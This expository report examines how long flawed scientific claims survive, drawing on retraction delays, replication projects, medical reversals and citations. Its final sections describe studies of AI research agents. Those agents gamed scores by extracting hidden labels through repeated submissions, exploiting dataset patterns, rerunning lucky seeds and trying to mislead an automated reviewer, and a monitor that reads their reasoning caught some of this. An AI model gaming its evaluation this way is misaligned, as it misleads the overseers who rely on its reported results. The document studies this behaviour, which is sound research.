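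Real surveys show the same pattern. *Retractions in cancer research* gives a mean delay of almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004, and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. Its newest papers dated from 2015, so no paper in the last group could have had a delay much longer than a decade. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024) gives a mean of eight months for COVID-19 papers. Intense scrutiny is probably part of the reason, but no paper on the disease was then much more than four years old.

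Sorting papers by year of retraction avoids this bias. When Steen and colleagues did so, the apparent improvement disappeared. The average delay was 29.6 months for retractions up to 2002 and 33.8 months for those in the following decade. This comparison is also distorted, because journals had begun to retract older papers than before. In rheumatology, the median delay was 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 in 2010–2019 and 17 in 2020–2023. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found that this difference could easily be due to chance.

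Venturini and colleagues report a far larger drop in the time to retraction, from a median of about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years recently, and they attribute at least part of it to faster detection. They left out papers published after 2021 to limit the bias, but papers from 2021 had still had only about four years in which to be retracted. The 1992 figure is also affected by a change in editorial habits, because half of the retractions of that year's papers came in about 2013 or later, when journals retracted far more readily. Steen and colleagues counted 452 retractions in the three decades up to 2002 and 1,595 in the next ten years. Journals have probably become faster at retracting papers, but by less than these comparisons suggest.

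### The share of retractions visible by a given date

A coverage curve gives the share of eventual retractions that have appeared by time T after publication. The simplest version assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a paper that will eventually be retracted has the same chance of retraction in each month that it still stands. With a median of m years,

C(T) = 1 − 2^(−T/m).

The table compares this curve, with its median set to two years, to three sets of actual retractions. The cardiology figures cover 445 papers and come from *Temporal Trends, Characteristics, and Citations of Retracted Articles in Cardiovascular Medicine*.

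| Time since publication | Constant hazard (illustration) | Steen and colleagues, biomedicine | Cardiology | Rheumatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | – | – | – |
| 1 year | 29% | 35% | 42% | – |
| 3 years | 65% | 68% | – | 69% |
| 5 years | 82% | 83% | 77% | 82% |

The simple curve fits well for the first five years and also passes close to Joëts and Mignon's quartiles, giving 24% at 285 days, 46% at 640 and 73% at 1,387. It is less reliable at both ends. Steen and colleagues found that the chance of retraction rises until about six months after publication and then falls, so the curve's figure for the first month is a guess. At ten years the curve gives 97%, but *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (2023) found 90%, which would make the share of retractions still to come about three times what a constant hazard implies. The observed percentages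 are also somewhat too high, because they leave out retractions that haven't happened yet. Steen and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that journals take at most 200 months to retract any paper that deserves it.

Holding back a reward for one year would therefore catch roughly a third of these retractions, and holding it back for five years would catch about four-fifths. Based on these shares from Steen and colleagues, the penalty in the earlier budget example would have to rise from 1.2 times the reward to about 3.4 times with a one-year deadline, or 1.4 times with a five-year one. Even these penalties would be high enough only if every false claim eventually led to a retraction, and many never do.

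### The "arsenic life" paper

In December 2010 *Science* published a paper reporting that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element found in all known life. Critics attacked the methods immediately, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). By mid-2011 *Science* had published eight technical comments, the authors' response and an editors' note. In 2012 it published two studies that had failed to reproduce the result. These studies suggested that the microbe stored arsenic safely but did not depend on it to live or reproduce, according to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*.

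*Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025. Its editors had never suspected fraud, and in 2012 they retracted papers only for manipulated data or for problems that authors reported. The journal later widened its rules to cover papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions, but it took up this case only after a *New York Times* reporter asked about it in 2024. In a blog post, the editors wrote that the original team had not purified the genetic material enough before testing it for arsenic, and that contamination explained the results.

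Most of the authors objected and stand by their data. One of them, the chemist Ariel Anbar, said they had already answered the contamination argument in 2011. The biologist David Sanders, who had long called for a retraction, replied that the evidence had never supported the conclusion. Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) describes a continuing argument over the precedent, in which the chemist Martyn Poliakoff has asked whether a prominent warning on the paper would have been enough.

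The claim lasted about six months, a year and a half or fourteen and a half years, depending on which event is taken as its end. A scheme that held back a reward for five years and checked only for retractions would have granted it in full, three years after the failed replications. Other papers may be in the same position, since the editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, told Retraction Watch that the journal had no plans to review every paper that had drawn technical comments.

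### What the record leaves out

Retractions are rare. Venturini and colleagues put the rate at 0.12% for papers published in 2021, so the absence of a retraction is weak evidence that a claim is true. Many results that later studies contradict are never retracted. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Journals had corrected only 21.5% of them. Some of the complaints were no doubt mistaken, but the figure suggests that a coverage curve based on retractions alone greatly overstates how many flawed papers come to light.

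Retracted papers are an unrepresentative sample of flawed papers. Misconduct accounts for 60% of retractions, according to Bradford, in *Rising Retraction Rates*, and a fifth of those in the health and basic life sciences between 2016 and 2025 came from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated manuscripts. Mohasel Arjomandi found that paper-mill retractions rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023. Publishers investigate and retract these papers in batches, so the delay is a poor measure of how quickly scientists notice a single wrong result. Fabrication by research agents may resemble these cases in some ways, but retractions for error, which are a minority, are a closer comparison for an inflated benchmark score or an honest mistake in the code.

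Editorial practice also affects when papers are retracted. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found that publishers' median delays ranged from weeks to years. Of every 10,000 papers, Elsevier had retracted about 4 and Hindawi about 320. Nearly all of the 354 retractions by ACM, the main professional society for computing, related to a single incident, and ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". A low retraction rate can therefore reflect either sound papers or a publisher's reluctance to retract.

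Changes in the retraction rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Venturini and colleagues estimate that the share of papers that end in retraction doubles every 5.6 years, but they cannot tell whether research is getting worse or detection is getting better. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, compares the rise to cancer screening, which finds more cases because more people are looking.

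### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces citations to a paper but doesn't stop them. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the year after, and 0.47 times as many two years after, when they still received about two citations each. Mohasel Arjomandi also cites a 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider, which found that only 5.4% of the passages citing papers after their retraction mentioned the retraction.

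Individual papers differ widely from these averages. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 retracted papers at random and found citation records for 397. Other works had cited 53% of them a year or more after the retraction, but the median paper had only one such citation, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. Even a promptly retracted paper can accumulate many citations. Joëts and Mignon mention a paper from May 2020 that its journal retracted the following month, and which had 1,872 citations by February 2025.

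Two studies report different effects of a paper's prominence on its citations after retraction. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that highly cited papers lost more citations, relative to similar papers, than little-cited ones did. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) compared retracted papers with their own past and found that citations rose after retraction for those with heavy news coverage. The findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Some of the extra citations may also come from critics.

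Papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi checked which of 10.5 million biomedical papers journals retracted between February 2024 and October 2026. The rate was 0.27% for papers citing one already-retracted paper and 0.035% for those citing none. Among papers from the same journal and year, those citing at least one retracted paper had roughly triple the odds of retraction. Such citations are still a weak early warning, since 84% of the later retractions were of papers that had cited no retracted work, and journals retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references.

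Corrections are also slow to reach sources outside the journals. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short*, examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 71.6% of them before the retraction or afterwards without mentioning it, and these lasted a median of 1,344 days. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific text for training language models, and estimated that it contained about a third of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a model trained on it could learn the claim without any sign of the retraction.

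## Replications and reversals: findings overturned without retraction

Journals retract very few of the findings later research contradicts. In the largest recent test, about half of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences failed to replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question did not find the same result. Even if only one in ten of these failures came from a false claim, and chance or differences between the studies explained the rest, about 5% of the papers would be wrong. That is roughly 40 times the 0.12% retraction rate that Venturini and colleagues calculated across all fields for papers from 2021. Many such papers don't deserve retraction, because an honest and careful study can reach a wrong answer by chance. But a scheme that delayed rewards and checked only for retractions would still reward nearly all of them.

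### Highly cited clinical studies

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, followed up the 49 original studies of treatments or preventive measures that he found with more than 1,000 citations. They were published from 1990 to 2003 in three leading general medical journals and a set of prominent specialist ones, and 45 claimed that the treatment worked. He then searched for other research on the same question that was better controlled or of similar size, which for a randomised trial meant at least 30% as many participants as the original.

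Later research contradicted seven of the 45 claims (16%). Another seven were exaggerated, because later research found the benefit to be at most half the original estimate, short-lived, or limited to some patients. Twenty claims (44%) replicated, and nobody had properly tested the remaining 11. Of the 34 claims that were tested, 41% proved wrong or exaggerated.

Hormone therapy after the menopause was one of the contradicted treatments. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed 48,470 women, reported 44% fewer coronary events among those taking hormones. A small randomised trial in 1995 found that hormones improved blood markers of heart risk, and its report inferred that they would also prevent disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial with 16,608 participants, found that oestrogen combined with progestin raised the risk of coronary events by 29%. The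 1995 trial was right about the blood markers, but they poorly predicted the treatment's effect on heart disease.

Later work contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from non-randomised studies, compared with nine of the 39 from randomised trials. Those nine trials had a median of 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for the other trials. Ioannidis warned that the later studies were not necessarily right, since they could differ from the originals in their patients or in the other treatments those patients received.

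*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* applied a similar method to newer studies. Only 24 of the 89 studies had a suitable replication, so most of these influential claims had lasted without a comparable test. Of those 24, 83% held up, against 59% in Ioannidis's sample. The difference may be partly due to method, because Ioannidis defined replication more broadly.

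### How soon systematic reviews need updating

A systematic review combines the available studies on a question, so it should be more stable than any one of them. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published from 1995 to 2005 and looked for the first sign that each needed updating. Signs included a main result or a death rate gaining or losing statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, new information about harm, and new caveats that would affect a doctor's decision.

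The median time to the first sign that a review was outdated was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). For 23% of the reviews, a sign appeared within two years, and for 7% it had already appeared when the review was published. Reviews of cardiovascular treatments became outdated at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

These figures avoid a bias in the retraction data because they include the 43 reviews that had shown no sign of needing an update by the end of the study. They suggest that a holding period based on retractions would be too short to catch outdated reviews. Five years would cover about four-fifths of the retractions in the biomedical record but fewer than half of the signs that a review needed updating. However, many of these signs only refine a conclusion. A review that correctly reported a benefit might need updating because researchers later discovered a side effect,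 and taking back the reward for that would be harsh.

### Reversed medical practices

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than an older alternative. Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, covered three journals over periods of seven to 15 years. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered prominent cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. The headline reversal rates range from 4% to 40%, largely because the studies divide the number of reversals by different totals.

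| Review | Reversals | Share of all studies of a medical practice | Share of studies testing an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 11% of 1,344 articles | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 randomised trials | 24% of 1,644 |
| Cancer journals | 64 | 4% of 1,542 randomised trials | 13% of 495 |

The last column is more useful here, because only a practice already in use can be reversed. The 40% figure can't be applied to medical practice as a whole, because researchers tend to run expensive trials of practices they already doubt, and editors may prefer trials with surprising results. Reversals can also be mistaken. Herrera-Perez and colleagues dropped 19 candidates because a systematic review contradicted them. Of the 396 they kept, systematic reviews confirmed 53% and were inconclusive for 28%, and the rest had no review.

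None of these reviews gives an average time to reversal, but Herrera-Perez and colleagues give dates for some of their cases. The US Food and Drug Administration granted bevacizumab early approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew the approval in 2011 after further trials showed no improvement in survival. Compression stockings became widely used after a trial in 2000, and a trial in 2009 found that they did not prevent blood clots after a stroke. Hospitals adopted a type of heart catheter in the 1970s, and in 2005 a trial found no benefit for patients with heart failure. Bevacizumab's approval required its manufacturer to keep testing the drug, which may be why that reversal took only three years.

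### The large replication projects

Replications are very rare in the behavioural sciences, according to *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting*, so the best estimates of how many findings would replicate come from projects that repeat many studies at once.

The newest of these is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It involved 865 researchers and also tested whether people and machines could predict which findings would replicate (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). For its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly selected papers published in 54 journals from 2009 to 2018. Cost and the availability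 of willing researchers then limited which papers teams could attempt. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

Replication succeeded for 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims by the most common standard, which is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics (24 papers) to 63.1% in education (13 papers), but with so few papers the difference could easily be due to chance.

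Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers published from 2010 to 2012. For positive findings, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the originals. The project had planned to repeat 193 experiments. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington, Denis and colleagues report that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly accessible for only four of the 193.

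SCORE and the cancer project each judged success by several criteria, and the success rates depend heavily on the criterion. The cancer figures below cover positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with a study's data.

| Criterion | What counts as success | SCORE, by paper | Cancer biology, by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
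| Same direction | The new effect points the same way | – | 79% |
| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined show a significant effect | 75% | 62% |
| Small telescopes | The new effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have detected | 69% | – |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | The combined data favour an effect over none | 59% | – |
| Prediction interval | The new result is within the range expected from the original, allowing for chance in both | 51% | 58% |
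| Subjective interpretation | The analysts judge that it replicated | 51% | – |
| Replication Bayes factor | The new data fit the original estimate better than no effect | 50% | – |
| Statistical significance | The new result is significant, with the same pattern | 49% | 43% |
| Sceptical p-value | The two studies together would convince someone who doubted the original | 49% | – |
| Correspondence test | The two estimates agree closely enough in a formal test | 45% | – |
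| Sum of p-values | The two studies' p-values add up to a small enough total | 42% | – |
| New effect in the original's interval | The original confidence interval contains the new estimate | 39% | 43% |
| Bayes factor | The new data alone favour an effect over none | 35% | – |
| Original effect in the new interval | The new confidence interval contains the original estimate | 29% | 18% |
| At least as large | The new effect equals or exceeds the original | – | 3% |

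Meta-analysis gives a high replication rate partly because it counts the original evidence again. If journals publish mainly the studies that happened to find large effects, the combined estimate will also be too high. Agreement in direction is an even weaker standard, since it would occur half the time by chance. A criterion based on confidence intervals is stricter and can count a replication as a failure because its effect was larger than the original. Errington and colleagues also combined five of their criteria and counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three. By that rule, 40% of the positive effects and 80% of the null effects (findings of no difference) replicated, or 46% overall.

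### Why a failed replication does not refute a finding

According to Tyner and colleagues, a true claim can fail to replicate because the replication misses the effect by chance, because its team makes a mistake, or because it differs from the original in a way that nobody expected to matter. For example, researchers repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus have to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country. Their choice depends on a theory of why the original effect occurred, and that theory may be wrong.

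How much a failed replication counts against a claim also depends on the expected size of the effect. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the replication, a false claim has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the right direction, and the replication has a 99.6% chance of detecting the effect at its original size, then a failure reduces the probability that the claim is true to about 0.4%. But published effects are often too large. If the true effect is half as big, the same study would detect it only about 64% of the time, and the claim would still have a 27% chance of being true after a failure. The failure is then strong evidence against the published size of the effect but much weaker evidence against its existence.

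A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may share a faulty measure or a confounder (an outside factor that produces the same pattern). A reward scheme that treated a single replication as final would therefore sometimes punish correct claims and reward wrong ones. Requiring two or more independent replications, or judging a single one by its effect size as well as its significance, would reduce the problem but cost more.

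### Citations of work that fails to replicate

Citations reward researchers after publication, so they could in principle correct an early misjudgement. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested this with 80 papers from three earlier replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had received on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the replication results were published, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

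Gelman and Ting (2024) pointed out in a blog post that the press release had misreported 153 additional citations as "153 times more". They also objected to sorting papers into replicable and non-replicable by whether one new study passed a significance threshold. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the relative size of the replicated effect instead, the relationship had the same direction but was only marginally significant.

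Other evidence suggests the gap is not general. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability. In Ioannidis's sample, the trials with contradicted or exaggerated results had a median of 149 citations a year, compared with 214 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it runs in the opposite direction from the gap.

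Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found that 228 psychology papers were cited less, on average, after failing to replicate than their earlier citation trends predicted. They averaged 20.8 citations a year instead of 24.1, a shortfall of about 14% that grew with time. The immediate drop disappeared in one of the study's alternative models, but the gradual decline remained in all of them.

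The two results may be compatible. Clark and colleagues included no papers that had replicated successfully, so they could not tell whether citations to those declined too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included both kinds. After adjusting for the papers' ages, they found that once the replication projects had reported, yearly citations fell by about nine for failed papers and about eight for successful ones. Some of the 14% decline may therefore reflect a general loss of interest in older psychology papers. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only one to four years of data after the replications, and a slow correction might not have shown up yet.

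Belief in a contradicted finding also seems to depend on where the contradiction is published and how the original authors respond. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports an experiment in which participants' belief averaged 78.9 points when another journal published the contradiction and the original authors did not acknowledge it, compared with 16.4 when the same journal published it and the authors accepted it. Journals and authors therefore have some control over how quickly a failed claim loses credibility, though neither gains much by speeding this up.

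### Did the timing of rewards cause these failures?

None of these studies varied when researchers received their rewards, so none can show directly that early rewards made findings fragile. They do show strong selection for positive results. Tyner and colleagues examined all 3,066 claims in 200 papers and found that 89.6% were statistically significant. A journal that accepts mainly significant results will also accept many that are due partly or wholly to chance, and these tend to shrink or vanish when someone repeats the study. The cancer project fits this explanation, since null effects replicated twice as often as positive ones. But it included only 15 null effects of the relevant kind, and a null effect can "replicate" because the new experiment is too small to detect an effect.

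Reviewers may also relax their standards for exciting claims, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest. Before the replications, experts bet on the outcomes in prediction markets and predicted them well, so reviewers with similar knowledge could presumably have spotted many of the weak papers. They may have judged an interesting but doubtful result worth publishing, which can be reasonable if others later test it. A reader of Gelman's blog offered a simpler explanation, that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, which doesn't require any lapse by reviewers. Either way, better use of what experts already knew could have caught some fragile claims without any delay.

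Registered reports help to separate the timing of a reward from what it depends on. *The challenges of replication* (2017) describes how the journal publishes the reviewed plan before the researchers collect any data. The researchers therefore earn much of the credit even earlier than in ordinary publication, and regardless of the result. If registered reports prove more durable, an early reward cannot be harmful in itself, and the harm would come from basing it on a result that nobody has yet tested properly.

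The cancer project used this format for its replications. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, it published plans to repeat experiments from 29 papers and completed 18 of the replication studies. The journal *eLife* published 17 of those and rejected one. Fewer than half of the positive effects had replicated, whereas 86% of the effects in the original papers had been positive, so negative results were clearly no great obstacle to publication. Even with this format, 11 studies were not completed, and four of those stopped before producing any experimental results.

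This comparison can't isolate the effect of settling credit early. The replication teams tested claims that the original authors had already selected as positive, so their success rate was bound to be lower. They also used larger samples on average and had no discovery of their own to defend. Comparing new registered reports with ordinary papers would avoid some of these problems but add others. Researchers who choose registered reports may already be more careful or may test riskier or safer hypotheses, and advice on the design could improve a study regardless of when credit is settled. A fair test would randomly assign similar proposals to the two formats and then replicate the results of both.

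### Typical delays

Delays are even harder to compare than success rates, because each study measures them between different events. In Clark and colleagues' sample, the average paper appeared in about 2007 and its failed replication in about 2017. Much of that decade was probably spent waiting for someone to attempt a replication, since psychologists began large replication projects only in the 2010s. A funder who ordered a replication on publication could get an answer much sooner. In the table, only the two averages marked "A" are roughly comparable. Both cover only papers already overturned, so they leave out the slowest cases.

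| Type of overturning | Delay | What the figure measures | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction, all fields | Mean 2.9 years (median 1.8) | Publication to retraction | A |
| Failed replication in psychology (Clark and colleagues) | About 10 years on average | Publication to failed replication | A |
| Failed replication in cancer biology (Errington and colleagues) | 9 to 11 years | Publication to the project's combined results in 2021 | No, the project's schedule set the delay |
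| Systematic review needing an update (Shojania and colleagues) | Median 5.5 years | Publication to first sign, counting reviews with no sign yet | No, includes reviews not yet outdated |
| Contradicted clinical claim (Ioannidis) | 7 and 11 years | Two hormone studies to the trial of 2002 | No, examples only |
| Reversed medical practice (Herrera-Perez and colleagues) | 3, 9 and about 30 years | Approval or wide use to withdrawal or contrary trial | No, examples only |

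## Controlled experiments: agents that optimise a score, and what later tests found

In human research, much of the delay comes from waiting for someone to recheck a result. Researchers who study AI agents can prepare the second check in advance. They let an agent raise a score, then run tests it never saw, and learn within days how much of the improvement carries over to new conditions. Anthropic released two large studies of this kind in 2026, with different results.

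### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with labels from a less capable one. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

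The agents tried to raise a score known as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, gives the formula as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after learning from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the pairs right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that copies its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, scores 0.

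Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague starting direction, then worked in parallel for five days. The agents could run experiments, share findings on a forum, and send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though their PGR was still almost three times the researchers'. The comparison is uneven because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

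### The best ideas on new data, mathematics, code and a production model

The 0.97 was measured on examples outside the training data, including some from different collections. But the agents could query the server as often as they liked, which in effect made the test set a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. For a stricter test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best ideas to new tasks, in which the student had to judge whether solutions to mathematics or coding problems were correct. They let themselves retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the scores.

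| Task | PGR of the best idea | PGR of the second idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences (where the agents searched) | 0.97 | – |
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Code | 0.47 | Made matters worse |

The best idea was half as effective on code but still recovered about twice as much as the best human-tuned method. The second idea relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker on code than on mathematics.

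The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The best configuration improved performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original chat data. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried on the production system.

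The method in the production trial prompts the strong model, before any training, to choose the better of two replies. It then uses the strength of that preference to correct doubtful labels from the teacher. On the production data, the preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and that the method itself may be sound. They had made the model answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. This is plausible, but a similar explanation would fit almost any failed transfer. Letting the model reason before each choice would test this explanation. If its preferences became stronger and the gain still did not appear, the method would be the more likely cause of the failure.

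### Shortcuts and lucky seeds

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, and it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had written them and learned which groups were more often correct. Agents also extracted hidden labels from the server by changing one prediction and resubmitting, since a higher score meant the new answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

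Other gains came from luck. A random seed determines the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently with each seed. Some agents tried many seeds and kept the best. In an extreme case, an agent used the best model to train the next generation and then repeated the process. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 seeds will be about 1.9 points above average. With teacher and ceiling 20 points apart, this adds about 0.09 to the PGR with no improvement in the method.

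Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same shortcuts again. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts like those on mathematics and code. The mathematics result also supports the best idea, because a lucky seed on chat data could not by itself have produced a PGR of 0.94 on a different task.

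Harder or unfamiliar test questions did not reliably expose the shortcuts. In mathematics and code, ideas that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the questions Wen and colleagues had chosen to differ from the training set, because those questions contained the same patterns.

### False results and narrow ones

A method's original score can be accurate even if the method fails a later test. The PGRs of 0.97 on chat preferences and 0.47 on code can both be correct if the method suits the chat task better than the coding task.

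The simplest way to tell a false result from one that holds only in certain conditions is to repeat the original test with new seeds and fresh examples from the same source. If the score drops, the original was inflated, but if it holds, a failure elsewhere shows the limits of the method. The method might still have worked in the production trial if the researchers had implemented it differently.

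A reward scheme should take back the reward for an inflated score but not for a true claim about a narrow problem. Agents would then have a reason to word every claim narrowly, so the scheme would also have to give larger rewards for broad claims that survive later tests.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

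The score combined three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured a method's improvement over the untrained model on each benchmark as a share of the gap to a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well if it neglected one benchmark.

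The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark withheld from the agents. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour in another. The methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and length of conversation. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues had used the withheld benchmark to choose which methods to audit and try on larger models.

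An AI monitor reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards and found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%), some of which involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26 cases the agent reran an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, in ten it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. One lucky rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the reported methods came from a detected attempt. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

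### Why the later methods held up better

The number of benchmarks is the best-supported explanation, because Chen and colleagues tested it. They gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two benchmarks the team had not seen. They then gave each of three teams a different jailbreak benchmark. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the winning methods' average change on the other tests was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using more benchmarks in the first check therefore prevented much of the failure that a later check would otherwise have found.

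The agents in August also had fewer ways to cheat. In April they submitted predictions for individual test examples, which let them run test programs and extract labels. In August they submitted a trained model and never saw the test examples. A monitor read the code before each run, and the agents had to describe each method before they knew its result. These barriers probably made shortcuts less successful, but Chen and colleagues did not remove them one at a time to measure their effects. The August agents also used a newer model and worked on a different problem.

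Some of the contrast comes from the standard of success. In the August tests on withheld benchmarks and larger models, a method succeeds if it beats an untrained model. The best idea from April would pass a similar test on both mathematics and code, since it recovered part of the gap on each. The August tests also changed less from the original experiments. Each withheld benchmark measured the same kind of failure as the original ones, and the largest model in the transfer tests had 14 billion parameters, whereas the April production trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once.

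Chen and colleagues did experiment on a production-grade model, but the result does not settle the question the April trial raised. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap measured by Petri, against 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising the Petri score directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent later test. The agent was also working on the production model itself instead of applying a method developed elsewhere.

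Even in the main study, a higher score did not always mean a better audit result. For deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4 and the top method to 5.7, a difference between the two methods that is well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore added little, though Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures. They also note that the top method's ranking score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

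The methods may also have had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any that significantly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but the tests had so few questions that only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points would have led to rejection. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be due to chance, but a fall in all ten suggests that the methods did weaken instruction-following. Other checks were more sensitive. In a separate week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions, including the one with the highest safety score, had become too likely to refuse harmless requests.

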